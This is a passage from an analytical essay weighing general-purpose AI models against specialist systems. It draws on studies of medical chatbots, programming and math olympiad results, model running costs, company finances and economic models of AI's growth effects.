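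Eric Oermann, the senior researcher on the NYU study, offered another explanation in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026). He said NYU's doctors tended to ask short questions, while the OpenEvidence questions were far longer. But the 20 randomly chosen examples that Feng and colleagues print are each no longer than a sentence, so length may not be the main difference.

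The grading also mattered, because the studies disagreed even on HealthBench questions. The general models did better on them in the NYU study, but when Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers to 187 of the questions, OpenEvidence won on accuracy by 14.1 points. The NYU researchers had applied HealthBench's scoring rules using the same three language models they were testing. Some of the rules also reward things that doctors may not care about. According to Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*, OpenEvidence complained that one of its answers lost 20% for lacking an email header.

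When Feng and colleagues had language models repeat the physicians' comparisons, the models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, although GPT-5.5 rated its own answers much more highly than the physicians had. Fixed scoring rules may therefore have lowered OpenEvidence's scores more than the models' bias toward their own answers did.

Feng and colleagues' study has a different weakness, because OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. Palmer reports that the company approached the researchers three days after the NYU study came out. It emailed 12,000 physicians, but only 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. However, none of the researchers work for OpenEvidence, and the statistician analyzed the results without knowing which system was which. Feng's team also released all the questions, answers and ratings, whereas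 the NYU team released only a sample of its real questions.

About half of the physicians already had OpenEvidence accounts, so they might have recognized its style or become used to it. OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy was 33.8 points among these users and 22.6 among non-users, so familiarity may have increased the lead but can't account for all of it. Answer length can't fully explain the lead either. Physicians tended to prefer longer answers, and GPT-5.5's were usually shorter than its opponents', but OpenEvidence still led by 17.2 points on accuracy when its answer was the shorter of the two.

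I trust each result only for the kind of question its study used, not for medicine as a whole. The exam questions add little evidence because they are public, and the general models may have seen the answers in training.

### The public dispute

OpenEvidence, which investors then valued at $12 billion, asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the NYU study and apologize. Its main scientific complaint was that the general models had probably been trained on the exam and HealthBench questions. The journal's reviewers had raised the same problem months earlier. It doesn't apply to the 100 real questions, because those were not public. UpToDate's owner complained that the real questions were too few and that outsiders couldn't repeat the test.

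OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system to power a competing tool at NYU, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann told Spichak that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the journal required. Kucharski pointed out that OpenEvidence had itself advertised a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam a year earlier, which made it awkward for the company to dismiss exam questions. In September, *Nature Medicine* published a letter questioning how widely the study's conclusions applied, according to Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026).

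Financial interests complicate much of this research. Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026) notes that a favorable Mayo Clinic study covered only five cases, and that the clinic has invested in the company. Exame describes a review of 11 OpenEvidence studies that found promising results but small samples and inconsistent methods.

### Other medical tests

A third group, ARISE, a network of researchers who evaluate clinical AI, tested safety. It wrote over 1,000 questions based on real requests for specialist advice and rated how much harm each possible recommendation could do. Palmer reports that four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, while the general models made them in 8.9% to 24.6%. The most common error was leaving out something critical. A tool that starts by finding the relevant guideline may be less likely to omit a step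 in it.

This is probably the best evidence for the clinical tools, because no company ran the test. But participation was optional, and UpToDate's owner did not take part. ARISE had also published its scoring rules and some sample cases before the companies gave it full access, so the companies could have prepared. One of the *Nature Medicine* reviewers noted that in an earlier version of the test, the best specialist product was only very slightly ahead of the best general model.

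In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, a blinded study at several centers, physicians preferred the answers of ChatGPT-5 Thinking, a general model, to those of two specialist products, OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed. European regulators have certified Prof. Valmed as a medical device, so certification doesn't guarantee that a specialist product will give better answers than a general one.

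None of these studies measured whether patients did better. ARISE also ran a trial in which physicians using GPT-5.4 made safer decisions than those using conventional resources, but often ignored the model's good advice. If physicians act on only half of a tool's correct suggestions, a hospital gets about half the benefit of a more accurate tool. The quality term in the break-even formula should therefore depend on how staff use the answers as well as on test scores.

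### Programming contests

Programming contests have clearer answers, since a computer can run each program and check whether it works. The International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, has six problems worth 100 points each. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem and get partial credit for programs that solve only some versions of it.

OpenAI (2025), in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, describes a specialist that it built for the 2024 olympiad. The company took o1, its general reasoning model, gave it more training on programming, and added a strategy that engineers had designed by hand:

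1. The system divided each problem into the parts that earn separate credit, and wrote 10,000 programs for each part.
2. It created random test inputs and ran every program on them.
3. It grouped together programs that always gave the same outputs, and ranked the groups using a learned score and the results of the tests.
4. It submitted programs from the highest-ranked groups, starting with the hardest part of the problem.

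This specialist, o1-ioi, scored 213 points, near the middle of the human contestants. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have scored about 156. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, its next general model, with almost none of this machinery. For each problem, o3 wrote about 1,000 programs, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computing to produce. They scored 395.64 points, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

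During training, o3 had learned to do some of the engineers' work itself, such as writing a slow but simple program to check the answers of a faster one. The comparison does not isolate the effect of specialization, because o3 also had more training and more recent data. OpenAI's results on Codeforces, a contest website with chess-style ratings, separate some of the effects. Extra training on programming raised o1's rating from 1673 to 1807, and the full strategy raised it to 2214, for a total gain of 541 points from specializing. The next general model reached 2724, which is 1,051 points above o1's original rating.

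Developers train their general models, including o3, heavily on programming because customers pay for models that can write code. But o3 did not need a system designed around the contest.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* reports that a year later, OpenAI entered the olympiad with a group of general models and placed sixth against 330 people. Hand-built strategies still helped weaker models. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. The model generated 5,000 programs for each part of a problem. Choosing which programs to submit at random earned 300.10 points. A strategy much like o1-ioi's, with a tournament in which the model compared pairs of programs, earned 446.75, just enough for gold.

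For the 2026 olympiad, many of the same researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA built a new specialist, described in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026). They trained general models on solutions to 22,000 contest problems and gave them a five-round strategy. In each round, the system wrote up to 200 programs, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used the scores to improve its next attempts. The specialist ran during the contest under the same time limits as the students and earned 535.4 points, while the best student earned 498.27. The specialist used up to 760 high-end processors.

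| Olympiad problems | System | Built for contests? | Score out of 600 | Gold threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1-ioi | Yes | 213 | about 360 |
| 2024 | o3 | No | 396 | about 360 |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Only the strategy | 447 | 438 |
| 2026 | NVIDIA's specialist | Yes | 535 | 361 |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon | No | 600 | 361 |

The last row comes from Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a set of tests that the company updated in late October. Vals AI ran each model in an ordinary coding assistant with no internet access. Unlike NVIDIA's specialist, the models could not submit a program and learn its score. Even so, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon solved every problem from the 2024, 2025 and 2026 olympiads. The older problems might have been in their training data, but the organizers released the 2026 problems only after the models had finished training. About two months after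 NVIDIA's result, the best general models did better than its specialist without any contest strategy.

NVIDIA's specialist still scored much higher than the model it started from, but most of the gain came from repeated attempts with feedback. On the 2025 problems, training on contest solutions raised the large model's single-attempt score from 45.5% to 50.7%. Five rounds of feedback raised that to about 84%. For the 2026 contest, Ficek and colleagues trained the specialist on solutions from a better teacher model, the general model GLM-5.2. This raised the single-attempt score to 59.4%, still below the 66.0% that GLM-5.2 itself scored on those problems.

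Some final adjustments for the 2026 contest, such as writing 1,000 programs in the last round, may not have helped. In five later runs without them, the same contest-trained model averaged 521.72 points, and its best run beat the live score. Ficek and colleagues did not report a 2026 score for the model without contest training, so it is unclear how much that training contributed.

Specialization made the most difference to a small model. NVIDIA's Nano has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time. Contest training more than doubled its single-attempt score, from 21.7% to 48.5%, slightly ahead of the large model without that training, which uses 55 billion parameters at a time. A company with a large volume of similar programming tasks might want a specialist because it is cheaper to run, even though a better general model exists.

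The same pattern appears in contests for adults. At the 2025 world finals for university teams, OpenAI's general models solved all 12 problems. Willison (2025), who writes about software, quotes an OpenAI researcher who said the models had no contest-specific training or special strategy. In 2026, an OpenAI system beat every finalist at AtCoder, a contest in Japan, scoring 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300. The system combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program that let it use more computing on each problem, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. General systems that win contests may still have software built around them, but that software no longer has to contain much knowledge of the contest.

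### Mathematics

General models overtook specialists in mathematics at about the same time. The specialists wrote formal proofs, in which a computer can check every step. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two of them in the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof proved statements in the formal language Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of gold. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took days, while students get 4.5 hours for each set of three problems.

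On the 2025 International Math Olympiad problems, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote the proofs in English within the students' time limit. The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025), citing Reuters, describes both as general-purpose reasoning models. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad* notes that specialist systems had previously done much better than general models. Neither company had released its winning model, and the general models that the public could use scored at most 13 points on the same problems, too few for a bronze medal.

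"General-purpose" described OpenAI's model better than Google's. In a post that Willison quotes, OpenAI's Noam Brown contrasted it with game-playing systems that researchers spend years building for one narrow domain. The same model was also the best performer in OpenAI's group at the 2025 programming olympiad, which is good evidence that it was not built for one domain. Willison, in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, calls Google's entry a "custom research model". Google had given it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general advice about olympiad questions. This made it somewhat specialized, but much less so than a system that can only write formal proofs.

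General models have since produced research results, including the 2026 proofs that Genewein and colleagues list. Formal languages are still useful in this work, mainly for checking proofs. A proof checker is about as narrow as a program can be, since it only decides whether each step follows from earlier ones, and that is partly why people can trust it. A general model can propose a proof in any area of mathematics and use the same checker to find its mistakes, so the narrow program is now a tool for the general model rather than a competitor.

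### Proteins, weather and chess

Dedicated systems compare better when the answer isn't naturally text. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional position of each atom in a protein from the protein's sequence of building blocks. Its designers trained it on well over 100,000 structures measured in laboratories. GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from 39 years of global weather records. It produces a ten-day forecast from the current state of the atmosphere in under a minute. A language model can explain either result, but it has had no comparable training in predicting atomic positions or air pressure across the globe. It can still run AlphaFold as a tool, as in the leukemia project, so a researcher can use both.

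Chess is a stricter test of general models, because they were trained on a great deal of text about it and can write moves as text. OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament for language models held by the data-science site Kaggle in August 2025. Magnus Carlsen, who commented on the final, guessed that o3 played at a rating of about 1200, the level of a casual club player. Carlsen's rating was above 2800, and the best chess program, Stockfish, is several hundred points stronger than he is.

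General models have improved a lot since that tournament, so the gap may now be smaller. But Stockfish is free and examines millions of positions a second on an ordinary computer. Even if a language model could match it by reasoning in words, it would need far more computing for every move. The model would do better to run Stockfish, which a coding agent could install in a minute or two.

### Which kind of system is likely to win

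A specialist's lead seems to last longest when it depends on something developers of general models can't easily copy. OpenEvidence has agreements with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and a major publisher of cancer guidelines, according to Exame. The general models in Feng and colleagues' study could search the web, but that wouldn't necessarily give them the full text of these sources. Accordingly, OpenEvidence's largest lead was in the quality of its sources, at 38.8 points when physicians saw only the text and 59.3 when they also saw the citations.

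By contrast, o1-ioi's main advantage was a clever procedure, and the next general model learned a version of it during training. Such an advantage lasts longer if the procedure uses a different kind of computation that needs much less computing power, as Stockfish's search does.

General models do especially well on tasks where a computer can mark the answers. Developers can train them on huge numbers of these problems without paying an expert to judge each one, which helps explain their rapid progress in programming and mathematics. A doctor's decision about whether to change a patient's treatment is much harder to mark automatically. Developers also need a reason to invest in a task. Chess games are easy to score, but developers have less reason to spend money on chess than on code, because few customers would pay for a general model's chess skill and the specialist program Stockfish already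 exists.

It also matters how easily a specialist product can benefit from progress in general models. A company that adds licensed journals to a language model can replace the model when a better one comes out and keep the journals. Microsoft's diagnostic panel can likewise run on different models. NVIDIA, however, would have to repeat its contest training for each new model.

This suggests different answers for the hospital's four tasks. A scan reader has a good chance of keeping its lead if its developer has millions of labeled images that hospitals won't release to anyone else. A drug checker needs a carefully maintained database, which a general model could also consult. Billing is less certain, because the hospital's past claims are valuable private data, but a general model could search them too, and many of the rules are public. Sorting patients by urgency seems the best candidate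 for a general model, because patients can arrive with almost any combination of symptoms and describe them in their own words.

The hospital should still test the products on its own cases, because the source of the questions seems to have mattered so much in medicine. This needn't take long. Half of Feng and colleagues' comparisons took physicians about two minutes or less, and at that speed 200 comparisons would take about seven hours. If the proportions of wins and ties were similar to theirs, the margin of error would be roughly 10 points either way, small enough to detect a lead like the one OpenEvidence had.

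## What is used and what it costs

A hospital that has tested AI products on its own cases still has to compare their prices. The price of a general model has to cover the computing for each use and, eventually, the research that produced the model. Both costs have changed a great deal since 2023.

### Small models for small jobs

An AI agent that fixes software or fills in forms calls a language model many times, often for small, repetitive jobs such as turning a request into a command in a fixed format. Belcak and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, argue that most of these calls don't need a large model. They say that a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times as much response time, energy and arithmetic to run as one with 7 billion. They take this figure from a survey and three online articles, not from their own measurements,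 and it is close to the ratio of the models' sizes, which is 10 to 25.

They also estimated what share of the language model calls in three agent programs could go to small models tuned for the purpose. The estimates were 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates the staff of a software company, 40% for Open Operator, which automates office workflows, and 70% for Cradle, which operates other programs by looking at the screen. For each program, they listed its uses of a language model and judged which were simple enough for a small one. They didn't test the estimates by replacing any calls.

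Even if both estimates are right, the total saving is much smaller than the saving per call. Suppose all calls to the same model cost the same, and a call to the small model costs a twentieth as much as a call to the large one. Moving 60% of the calls to the small model would cut the bill to 40% + (60% ÷ 20) = 43% of what it was. For the three programs, the bill would fall by 38% to 67%. The real saving is probably smaller, because the difficult calls stay with the large model and tend to use more tokens.

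A specialist also needs enough work to keep its hardware busy, because a server costs about the same to rent whether or not anyone is using it. If a small model is 20 times cheaper at full load, but its server is busy 3% of the time and the large model's servers are busy 60% of the time, the two cost the same per token. Belcak and colleagues accept this objection as valid and say "the jury is still out".

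NVIDIA employees wrote the paper. The company sells chips for running models of every size and publishes small models, including some the paper praises. It isn't obvious whether wider use of small models or large ones would earn it more, since the data centers that run large models are also its customers.

In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) measured the energy used by a general model with 1.7 billion parameters on one NVIDIA B300 chip. Each token took 0.99 joules when the chip served one user and 0.35 joules when it served 16, though each user then waited three times as long for a token. The arithmetic needs only 0.0009 joules. Much of the rest goes on moving data in and out of memory, and some on software steps that take over a millisecond per token however small the model is. Making a model ten times smaller therefore doesn't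 necessarily cut its energy use per token tenfold.

Their company, Exstill, wants to sell a chip built around a single model design. Developers could load it with different parameters for different jobs, such as screening messages for safety or answering financial questions. The company estimates that the chip would use 690 times less energy per token than a B300 when each serves 12 users, but nobody has manufactured it yet. If it works, it would make small specialist models much cheaper to run, and they would all share the fixed cost of one chip design.

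### Cheap, small and narrow

Buyers can also save money without choosing a small or narrow model. Amazon released Ergo, a model anyone can download, on December 1, 2026. Ergo completed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own software engineering test, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. The newsletter The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85% at ten times the cost.

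A price difference between a small model and a large one doesn't measure the cost of breadth, because size and breadth don't always go together. The model that Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured is small but general, and NVIDIA's programming-contest specialist was large but narrow. Ergo is large, with 1.1 trillion parameters, of which it uses 55 billion for each token. It isn't very narrow, since Amazon designed it for coding but also sells it for other professional work. ITPro's *AWS unveils Amazon Ergo, a new open-weight AI model* (2026) reports that Amazon's head of AI, Matt Wood, attributes the low price partly to developing the model together with the company's own chips.

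A more expensive model can be the better buy when failures are expensive. On Amazon's coding tests, Ergo cost an average of $1.41 per task, according to Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model*. If Opus 5.5 costs ten times as much, or $12.69 more per task, and succeeds 20 percentage points more often, it is worth the extra money whenever a failed task costs more than $12.69 ÷ 0.20, or about $63. A programmer can easily spend $63 worth of time finding and repairing bad code. Ergo looks better for tasks that a company can check automatically and rerun.

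Sellers of general models have cut their prices too. In July 2026, Amazon's cloud service, AWS, lowered its prices for the two cheaper versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 by up to 80% (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models*, 2026). In the billing example, an 80% cut would raise the specialist tool's break-even point from 5.6 million uses a year to 50 million.

### The cost of a frontier model

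Poleg shows that the cost of the most expensive training runs has grown about tenfold since GPT-4 appeared in 2023. It has roughly doubled each year, slightly slower than the earlier trend. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. According to Epoch AI's account of the same work, chips and other hardware made up 47–67% of the development cost of the models studied, research staff 29–49%, and energy only 2–6%.

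The accounts Anthropic published in 2026, before selling shares to the public, are a better guide to the whole fixed cost because they include failed experiments and unreleased models. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of that year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of its models, and at most $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. At that rate, the fixed cost is about $12 billion a year before salaries, far more than the $1 billion in the break-even example.

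A company that stays behind the leaders can spend much less. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) examines the accounts of two Chinese developers of general models. In a recent 12-month period, MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development and Z.ai spent $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. Followers can skip the leaders' failed experiments and train on the leaders' outputs. Anthropic says that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. A follower's spending therefore doesn't include all the spending that made its model possible.

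### The bakery and the camera

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when it pays to build a vision system for a single task. They imagine a bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients for spoilage. A camera and a trained model might do this, but would save the bakery only about $14,000 a year in wages.

Svanberg and colleagues estimate that such a system would cost $1,765,000 to engineer and $242,840 a year to maintain. Spread over the five years they expect it to last, this is about $596,000 a year, so the bakery would need about 200 bakers to break even. In their bare-bones version, data and computing are free and a small team does the work for $165,000, plus $122,840 a year. The bakery would still need more than 50 bakers to break even.

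They then repeated the comparison for 414 vision tasks across American businesses. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker has to be, and used earlier experiments to estimate what a model of that accuracy would cost. Firms building their own systems would find it worth automating tasks that account for 23% of the wages paid for vision work. The share was 49% with the bare-bones costs, and 88% if one system per task could serve the whole country. The engineering figures come from one project, which predicted time series rather than recognizing images, but doubling the engineering costs or cutting them by 80% did not change the overall findings.

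*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) updates this work with a model in which firms can automate part of a task. Each gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so a firm may do best to let the system handle the easy cases and keep a person for the rest. Under this model, systems built by individual firms would be worthwhile for 10.8% of vision wages and shared national systems for 99.6%, a wider gap than in the earlier study. The drop from 23% to 10.8%, even though the new model allows more kinds of automation, suggests that the exact figures depend heavily on the assumptions, but the effect of sharing is large in both studies.

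In 2024, Svanberg and colleagues doubted that firms would quickly start sharing vision systems. They reasoned that a company selling a vision service would have to win over thousands of firms, and that a system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumors in ultrasound scans. They also thought general models would probably not replace specialized ones entirely, because firms keep much of the necessary data private and because progress seemed to be slowing.

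The slowdown did not come, and general models have partly solved the problem of winning customers. A vendor of single-task systems has to sell each one separately, while a firm that already pays for a general model can try a new task without signing another contract. At 5 cents a use, the bakery's $14,000 would pay for the model to check 280,000 photographs a year, or over 750 a day. The bakery would still have to find out whether the model can recognize spoiled flour, and someone would have to take the photographs. The point about private data has held up better. One of the firms that Svanberg and colleagues studied wanted to identify its own spare parts from customers' photographs, and a general model can't do that unless the firm supplies information about the parts.

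The US government's occupational database lists 18,796 tasks. At an engineering cost of $596,000 a year each, specialist systems for all of them would cost about $11.2 billion a year, close to the $12 billion that Anthropic spends on computing for research. The comparison is rough, because the specialists' figure leaves out data and the cost of fitting each system into every workplace. Many of the tasks are also physical, so neither approach can yet do them all. But Anthropic's fixed cost is now high enough that a complete set of specialists is a serious alternative on paper. OpenAI and Google also pay for much the same research, so the economy pays that fixed cost several times.

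### What people use

There are few good figures on how AI work divides among general models, tuned models and dedicated software, partly because sales figures combine them. Businesses that reach Claude through their own software account for most of Anthropic's revenue, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*. Some use it for general office work, while others build it into specialist products that they sell.

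Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 17% of biology preprints (papers posted before journal review) acknowledge using a language model, nearly as many as acknowledge specialized AI tools such as AlphaFold. This is notable because biologists have some of the best specialist AI in any science. However, an acknowledgment doesn't show how much the tool contributed. A language model may only have polished the English in a paper whose main result came from AlphaFold, and some authors may not mention using one at all.

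*How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study of OpenAI's own records by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, found that about 700 million people were sending this general system 18 billion messages a week by July of that year. Nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing. Each of these categories contains thousands of requests that nobody would build a separate product for. Most of the messages had nothing to do with paid work, so a survey of business software would miss them.

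Businesses are also spending much more on AI. Nearly 12,000 organizations now pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier, and about 250 pay at least $10 million, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times). *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026.

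The largest customers have the most to gain from specialists, since $10 million a year would pay for about 17 of the systems that Svanberg and colleagues describe. Some companies are moving work from the most expensive models to cheaper ones that they can download, according to Fortune (2026). In the article, Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, says that many jobs don't need the biggest model. Amazon profits from this shift because it rents out the computers that run the cheaper models. Most of these models are also general, so the companies mainly give up some quality rather than breadth.

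### BloombergGPT

In March 2023, the financial-data company Bloomberg announced its own language model, BloombergGPT. It had 50 billion parameters, and about half of its training text was financial, including documents the company had collected over decades. Training it took about 1.3 million hours of processor time, which would cost $2.6 million at $2 an hour. It did better on financial tests than publicly released models of similar size.

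But OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared GPT-4 with BloombergGPT in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On questions that required calculations with figures from company reports, GPT-4 got 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. GPT-4 was also better at judging whether financial news was positive or negative, though it was not better on every task. Bloomberg did not release its model, so outsiders can't tell how much use the company got from it.

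GPT-4 cost far more to develop than Bloomberg's model, with chips and staff each costing tens of millions of dollars by Cottier and colleagues' estimate. A comparison at equal budgets might have had a different result. But Bloomberg's competitors could use GPT-4 for a small fee each time, because millions of other users were helping to pay for its development. Competing with a model whose cost is shared this way is the main difficulty for any firm that trains its own from scratch. Bloomberg's lasting advantage was its data, which it could give to a general model instead.

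### What sales can and can't show

Sales figures show what people buy at current prices, and those prices have not always covered costs. In 2024, Anthropic spent $1.94 on servers for every dollar from paying customers, according to The Decoder, citing The Information. Investors paid the difference. Tom's Hardware calculates that by the first half of 2026, the company kept about 85 cents of each dollar after serving costs.

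Both situations can mislead a buyer choosing between a general model and a specialist. The billing tool discussed earlier costs $250,000 a year plus half a cent per use. In both cases below, the buyer breaks even at 5.6 million uses a year, but the break-even point for the economy as a whole differs between them.

| Anthropic's finances in | Price per use | General model's serving cost | Buyer's saving with the tool | Real saving in running costs | Uses a year for the tool to benefit the economy |
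|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 cents | 9.7 cents | 4.5 cents | 9.2 cents | 2.7 million |
| First half of 2026 | 5 cents | 0.75 cents | 4.5 cents | 0.25 cents | 100 million |

With the 2024 finances, a buyer with 4 million uses a year would choose the general model even though the specialist would use fewer resources. With the 2026 finances, a buyer with 10 million uses would build a specialist that saves the buyer $200,000 a year but costs the economy $225,000, because most of the buyer's savings would otherwise have gone to the developer as margin. The example assumes that Anthropic's averages apply to this task and ignores the shortage of chips. Anthropic says that customers want more computing than it can supply, so a use that costs Anthropic 0.75 cents may displace one that another customer values more.

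The margin helps pay for research, so it isn't all profit. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $693 million over those six months, although it made its first quarterly operating profit in the last three. It has also signed contracts for future computing, and Tom's Hardware estimates that the five biggest will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice the company's annualized revenue in mid-2026. Revenue has since grown, to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, but Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* notes that growth has slowed and that the company needs hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recover this spending. If revenue falls short of that, investors will have paid for part of what customers use today.

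Some of the investors are also suppliers. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing, resell Claude to their customers and offer competing models. They may accept a poor return on the shares if the investment brings business to their data centers, so the amount invested in general models is an imperfect measure of how useful investors think those models will be.

Revenue also excludes benefits and harms to people outside the sale. AlphaFold's predictions are free, so they add nothing to its share of the market, however many drugs they help to develop. MiniMax and Z.ai benefit from OpenAI's published successes without paying for them. The price of a general model doesn't include the damage if someone uses it to break into a hospital's computers. A government deciding what to fund would need to estimate these effects separately, because the best-selling kind of AI could be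 underfunded or overfunded from society's point of view.

### Hanson's forecast after 29 years

Hanson suggested in 1997 that the boundary between the general work of people and the narrow work of computers "may move slowly". Nobody can judge the forecast's accuracy exactly, because it gave no dates and depended on people keeping the most general reasoning for themselves. It mostly held for about 25 years, as companies bought huge amounts of software, nearly all of it narrow. Hanson's post also mentions a British panel that reached a similar conclusion about AI research in the early 1970s, so by 2022 this kind of skepticism went back about half a century.

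Since then, a single kind of system has quickly become able to draft letters, write software and prove theorems. Its developers' revenue has grown about as fast as that of any companies of their size in history.

Hanson was right that breadth is expensive, but underestimated how valuable it can be in software. Hanson reasoned that employers wouldn't pay much for more breadth because they already leave most of their workers' breadth unused. But a worker can do only one job at a time, so a billing clerk's talent for botany is worth almost nothing to the employer. Copies of a model can do thousands of different jobs at once. A hospital may use only a small part of what the model can do, but a law firm and a botanist use other parts, and all of them share the cost.

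Hanson also expected computers to take the routine, specific tasks first, but in many small businesses roughly the reverse has happened. Li and colleagues calculate that more than 99.99% of American firms are too small to justify building even one vision system of their own. In the five-person bakery, the bakers still check the flour by eye, but the owner can ask a general model to draft a lease or explain a tax rule for a few cents.

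## What models of the whole economy say

Sales figures reflect what AI can do now. To estimate what people would gain from systems that could do nearly any job, economists have to model the whole economy, including the work that AI still can't do.

### Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the American research organization RAND, offers the most direct comparison, between two imagined futures. In Tool World, AI consists of narrow systems that help people but never replace them. In Agent World, AI systems can do any job at least as well as an average worker, without supervision, and companies can copy them. Sytsma means these as extremes and expects the real future to fall between them.

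Both worlds start in 2025 with the same people, machines and technology. Output in Tool World is:

***Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *L*)^0.65**

*K* is physical capital, such as buildings and machines, *L* is the number of human workers, and *A* is the level of technology. In Agent World, AI agents count as extra workers:

***Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × (*L* + *ωN*))^0.65**

*N* is the number of agents, and *ω* is the number of people whose work each agent does. Sytsma sets *ω* between 1 and 10. If there were as many agents as people and each agent did one person's work, output would rise by 57%, even with the same machines and technology.

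Technology improves through research, though new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, agents do research themselves, and each does as much as 1 to 20 people.

The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware there is and how much computing each agent needs. Each year the economy spends between 0.3% and 10% of its output on hardware, which gets 15% cheaper a year until it costs a hundredth of its 2025 price. Sytsma's range for the computing an agent needs runs from roughly what a human brain might do in a working year to 1,000 times as much. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, agents can also help make more agents, so each unit of hardware supports more of them as computing gets cheaper.

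Nobody knows the right values for most of these AI figures, so Sytsma ran the model up to 2045 a thousand times, each time with random values from the ranges.

| | Mean yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Mean size of the economy in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.97 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 |

Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average and ended up about 3.6 times as large. But the median difference was 2.6 points, and at the median growth rates Agent World would end up about 1.65 times as large. The average is much higher because in some runs Agent World's economy became several orders of magnitude larger.

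Tool World came out ahead in about 2% of runs, by around 0.1 points a year. In those runs, computing was scarce and the agents were inefficient. The formulas also seem to include AI tools for human researchers only in Tool World, although real researchers could use both tools and agents. This omission would put Agent World behind until it had enough agents.

The conversion rate from hardware to agents had the largest effect on the results. The share of output spent on computing and the agents' skill at research also had large effects. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts American investment in AI computing at 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share. The midpoint of Sytsma's range for computing spending is over 5% of output, so many of the runs use far higher spending than today's.

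The biggest gains also required agents to take over almost all research. By 2045, Agent World's annual growth rate was over 25 percentage points higher than Tool World's when agents made up at least 90% of researchers, but only slightly higher when they made up less than a quarter.

### What the comparison says about breadth

Tool World does worse largely because of how Sytsma defines it. The size of the human population limits its output, so Sytsma finds the result unsurprising. Its tools also raise output only by speeding up research, which employs about 0.5% of workers. In this model, a billing tool that let every clerk process twice as many claims would add nothing to production. That helps explain why, after twenty years of AI, Tool World is only 3% richer than a world without AI.

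The model assumes that Agent World's agents are safe and can substitute perfectly for people, and that the workers they displace cause no disruption. These assumptions strongly favor Agent World, so Sytsma treats the result as an upper limit on its benefits. To make up for the lost output through 2045, Tool World's other advantages would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times 2025 GDP, depending on how much people dislike risk. Sytsma considers this a fairly low bar if those advantages include preventing a catastrophe.

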